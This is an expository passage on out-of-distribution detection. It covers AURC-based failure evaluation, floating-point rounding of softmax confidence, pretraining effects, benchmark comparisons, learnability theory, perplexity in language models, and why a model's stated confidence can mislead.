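Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using confidence both to detect unfamiliar inputs and to predict the classifier's errors, but these tasks can conflict. A photograph of a dog breed missing from the training set is new in some sense, but "dog" is still the right answer. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that in most research on OOD detection, the stated goal is to catch a classifier's failures, but the evaluation measures how well a score separates two datasets. Such a test rewards a detector for accepting a familiar image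 even if the classifier mislabels it. The test also depends on what counts as an outlier, which they consider highly subjective when only an image's appearance has changed.

They instead measured the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all possible confidence thresholds. For example, if one of four predictions is wrong and has the third-highest confidence, the error rates after accepting the one, two, three and four most confident predictions are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, an average of 0.146. If the wrong prediction has the lowest confidence, the average is 0.0625. Lower values are better, and AURC falls when the classifier makes fewer errors and when the confidence score ranks those errors lower.

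The table shows some results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. The values are AURC multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better. They are comparable only within a row, because the share of new images differs between tests.

| Test images | Confidence | Largest logit | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New images of the same kind | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Unseen subclasses of known classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
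| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes (CIFAR-10) | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| New classes (SVHN) | 456 | 452 | 470 |

Confidence was the best of the three scores when the correct class was one the classifier could choose, but not when the classes were new. Across six collections, including wildlife camera pictures and microscope images of tissue, softmax confidence, sometimes averaged over 50 runs with random units switched off, was best or close to best except on new classes. None of the more elaborate methods beat it across the whole range.

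The distance score did especially badly on unseen subclasses, plausibly because their features are unusual even when the classifier labels them correctly. The score would then rank correct predictions near the bottom. The same sensitivity to unusual features helps when the class itself is new.

These experiments are also a reason to be cautious about measures meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty. In theory, such a measure should do well on new classes, while a measure of label uncertainty should do well on familiar images. Jaeger and colleagues compared one of each, computing both from runs with random units switched off. The measure of label uncertainty was generally better on familiar images, but the epistemic measure had no such advantage on shifted images.

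### Confidence that rounds to one

Some of the apparent weakness of confidence as a sign of novelty comes from rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number can't represent any value between about 0.99999994 and 1. With two classes, confidence therefore rounds to exactly 1 when the logit gap exceeds about 17, so the detector can't distinguish a gap of 18 from a gap of 40.

Such rounding is common in accurate models. Jaeger and colleagues found that it affected 82% of confidences for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC for separating the classifier's correct predictions from its errors was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers and 0.859 with 32-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, which save disk space, it was 0.693. They recommend computing softmax with 64-bit numbers or dividing the logits by a temperature first. Without either fix, another score can appear better than confidence only because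 it avoids the rounding error.

Greater precision restores the order of the gaps, so it can't help when a new image has a larger gap than most familiar ones.

### Pretraining on more kinds of image

Despite the results so far, some classifiers' confidence is good at distinguishing new classes from familiar ones. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took models already trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes, and trained them further on CIFAR-100. They then tested whether the models could detect CIFAR-10 images, which is difficult because both datasets contain animals and vehicles. The best earlier AUROC on this test was about 0.85.

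| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual network, smaller | 87.0% | 0.812 | 0.817 |
| Residual network, larger | 91.6% | 0.837 | 0.901 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 0.902 | 0.953 |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 0.919 | 0.955 |

A hybrid of a residual network and a transformer reached 0.962 with the distance score. The researchers also tried the task themselves and estimated human performance at 0.96, though on an easier version in which they only had to remember the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

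The larger residual network was slightly more accurate than the vision transformer, but its confidence was a much worse guide to novelty. Accuracy on the known classes therefore doesn't determine how well confidence detects new ones. Neither does pretraining, since all four models were pretrained. Using labels during pretraining also helped. Confidence detected new classes with an AUROC of 0.813 in a vision transformer pretrained without labels, and 0.888 in one pretrained with labels and stopped early so that its accuracy was about the same.

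An AUROC of 0.92 still leaves many errors. If the scores of familiar and new images are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images also accepts about 37% of new ones. With an AUROC of 0.96, that figure falls to about 20%.

The CIFAR-10 images may also not have been entirely new to these models. ImageNet-21k has so many classes that it almost certainly includes pictures of cats, trucks and frogs. Li and colleagues saw the effect of such overlap when they compared 54 models. Models with higher accuracy on ImageNet were generally better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images. But detection jumped for models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the collection those images came from, even though their accuracy was hardly different. The pretrained models had already learned features for the "new" classes, so these results don't show how they would handle objects absent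 from their pretraining.

This objection matters less in practice than in theory. If pretraining covers most of what a camera will record, few inputs will be unlike the pretraining data, even if many belong to classes that aren't on the classifier's list. Fort and colleagues went further and trained a simple classifier on the transformer's features with one example image of each new class. This raised the AUROC to 0.987, and ten images per class raised it to 0.995. But this method requires someone to know the new classes in advance, which turns novelty detection into ordinary classification.

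### Comparisons across many methods

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared nearly 40 detection methods on ImageNet under the same rules and found that none was best on every dataset. The benchmark removes images whose content overlaps with the known classes, including 1,203 from one set used against CIFAR-10. It also tunes methods on different classes from those in the final test. Several earlier studies had tuned methods on the test images, which makes the results look better than a user could expect.

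The benchmark separates *near* OOD images, which resemble the familiar ones, from *far* ones. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains other photographs of objects, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenes. Similarity of content is harder to define for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the researchers grouped the sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. They report a large gap between the two ImageNet groups, but grouping the sets by detector performance partly guarantees a gap.

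They also tested what happens when the familiar group includes images whose appearance has changed, such as a blurred dog. An ideal detector would accept the blurred dog and reject a sharp picture of an unknown animal. All the methods had serious difficulty doing this. Li and colleagues point out that designers build classifiers to ignore changes in appearance. A convolutional network, for example, responds in much the same way to an object wherever it appears in the picture. The better a classifier ignores such changes, the less its probabilities can reveal them.

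Both groups of researchers agree that the user must decide which changes matter. A hospital that buys a new scanner usually wants the classifier to keep working, and a warning on every scan would be useless. But it would want a warning if the scans showed a disease missing from the training set.

### What familiar examples alone can teach

Other researchers have studied whether any method could detect novelty reliably after seeing only familiar examples. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) call the task *learnable* if, as the number of familiar examples grows, some procedure's error approaches the lowest error that its class of detectors can achieve. The procedure must do this for every pair of familiar and new distributions in a stated collection, with one rate of improvement that holds for all of them.

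If the collection includes every possible pair, the task isn't learnable, because familiar and new inputs can overlap. In the extreme case, they are identical, and a fraction α of inputs is new. Accepting everything gives an error rate of α, and rejecting everything gives 1 − α, so the best choice is to accept if α is below one half and to reject otherwise. But the training data contain only familiar examples, so they provide no information about α. A procedure that accepts everything has an error rate of 0.9 when α is 0.9, although rejecting everything would have given 0.1.

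Fang and colleagues express this as a necessary condition. For every α, the lowest achievable error on the mixture must equal

(1 − α) × (lowest error on familiar inputs) + α × (lowest error on new inputs).

In the example, a detector that accepts everything makes no errors on one group, and a detector that rejects everything makes none on the other, so the two lowest errors are both zero. The formula therefore gives zero for every α, but the true minimum is the smaller of α and 1 − α. The condition fails because no single detector is best for both groups.

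Novel inputs can be hard to detect even when their distribution doesn't overlap with that of the familiar ones. Suppose the familiar examples are 1,000 points spread along a line. They might come from a distribution that covers the whole stretch, or from one that covers only short intervals around those points, leaving gaps where new inputs fall. Both explanations fit the training data perfectly, but a detector should treat inputs in the gaps as familiar under the first and as novel under the second.

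Fang and colleagues study detectors built from fully connected ReLU networks, including those that put a threshold on confidence. They prove that the task is learnable for all separated pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite, in which case a large enough network suffices. Digital images satisfy this condition, but that is not very reassuring, because there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. The paper presents the theorem as support for methods based on confidence, but the support is limited because the theorem shows only that a suitable network and learning procedure exist. It doesn't show that ordinary training of a classifier would find the network.

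### When the gap is wide enough

New inputs are easier to detect reliably if they are all at least some minimum distance from familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, analyse a cautious rule that rejects an input if any pair of distributions in the collection could explain the training data and also produce that input as new. If every new input must lie more than a distance τ from every familiar one, the rule accepts everything within τ of some training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts a new input, and although it wrongly rejects familiar inputs at first, these errors disappear as the training examples fill in the familiar region.

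The number of examples needed can be enormous. If familiar inputs fill a square with sides of length 1, covering it takes at least 32 discs of radius τ = 0.1. Covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of the same length takes at least about 4 billion balls of that radius. Real images occupy a much smaller part of their space than this, but the example shows why we can conclude little about a particular training set from a proof of eventual success.

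Garov and Chaudhuri also relax the definition of learnability to let the number of examples needed depend on the distributions. Even then, separation without a minimum gap is not enough to make the task learnable, which disproves a conjecture in the earlier paper. But the task becomes learnable if the density of either the familiar or the new distribution changes smoothly, because new inputs then can't be confined to arbitrarily narrow gaps between training examples. If the familiar inputs also lie in a region of limited size, one sample size works for all distributions in the collection.

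All these results concern the worst case within a collection of distributions. They rule out a detector that works for every kind of novel input, but not one that works for the kinds likely to arise with a particular camera or at a particular hospital. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real datasets are better behaved than the worst case. Fang and colleagues similarly distinguish far inputs, for which detection is learnable under suitable conditions, from near ones, which may overlap with familiar inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) later extends the theory to commonly used performance measures and again finds both impossible and learnable cases.

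The positive results also describe detectors that measure closeness to the training examples. They don't imply that a classifier's confidence falls with distance from those examples, and Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence usually rises eventually as that distance grows.

### Perplexity in language models

A language model that generates text resembles both a classifier and a density model. At each step it acts as a classifier whose classes are *tokens*, the words and pieces of words in its vocabulary. The product of the token probabilities is the likelihood of the whole text. To correct for length, researchers often report *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, they take 6 bits in total, or 1.5 bits each, and the perplexity is about 2.8.

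The results on density also apply to language models, because the entropy-plus-divergence identity holds for any probability model. Unfamiliar text can therefore have a low perplexity if it is predictable enough. Suppose a nonsense phrase of five tokens appears 40 times in a row. If each token of the first copy takes 15 bits and each later token takes 0.1 bits, the text averages 0.47 bits per token, a perplexity of 1.4. Ordinary prose at 3 bits per token would have a perplexity of 8. The repeated nonsense is like the uniform grey image to which a flow assigns a higher likelihood than any photograph.

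Familiar text can also have high perplexity. The opening of a letter could continue in hundreds of sensible ways, each with low probability, even if the model has seen thousands of similar letters. This is label uncertainty again, with tokens as the labels.

Experiments support this reasoning. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2023) found that perplexity was a poor score for detecting unfamiliar inputs to models that summarise or translate text. Distances between the models' internal features worked better. The likelihood ratios from the previous section are another way to correct for text that is predictable in general.

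The ReLU theorem, by contrast, is at most an analogy for these models, because text can't be scaled up the way a numerical input can. An unusual prompt is a new combination of familiar tokens, and no theorem describes how confidence must change as prompts get stranger. Softmax probabilities still always sum to one, however. "I don't know" can be one of the continuations that share this total, but it gets a high probability only if training has made it likely in that context.

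### Stated confidence and recognised names

A user can also ask a language model how confident it is. The reply, such as "90%", is itself generated text and needn't match the probabilities of the tokens in the model's earlier answer. Those token probabilities depend on wording. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "The capital is Paris" a probability of 0.4, it gives the fact a probability of 0.9, which neither figure shows alone. Stated confidence can in principle avoid this problem, but it will reflect how much a question resembles the training data only if the model learns that connection in training, and the connection may not extend to unfamiliar kinds of question.

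Interpretability research at Anthropic suggests one way a language model can fail to signal low confidence when it lacks the relevant knowledge. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the company's researchers traced what determines whether one of its Claude models answers questions about people. They found a mechanism that makes the model decline by default, and features for well-known names that suppress it. If a name is familiar to the model but it has learned little about the person, these features can still suppress "I don't know", and the model may then invent an answer.

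This resembles Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, in which an image classifier detects new objects by the absence of familiar features. In both cases, one familiar part of an input can hide that the rest is new. But the mechanisms differ. A classifier needs no special training to produce a low logit for an unfamiliar image, while a language model declines to answer because its developers trained it to, and they could change that.
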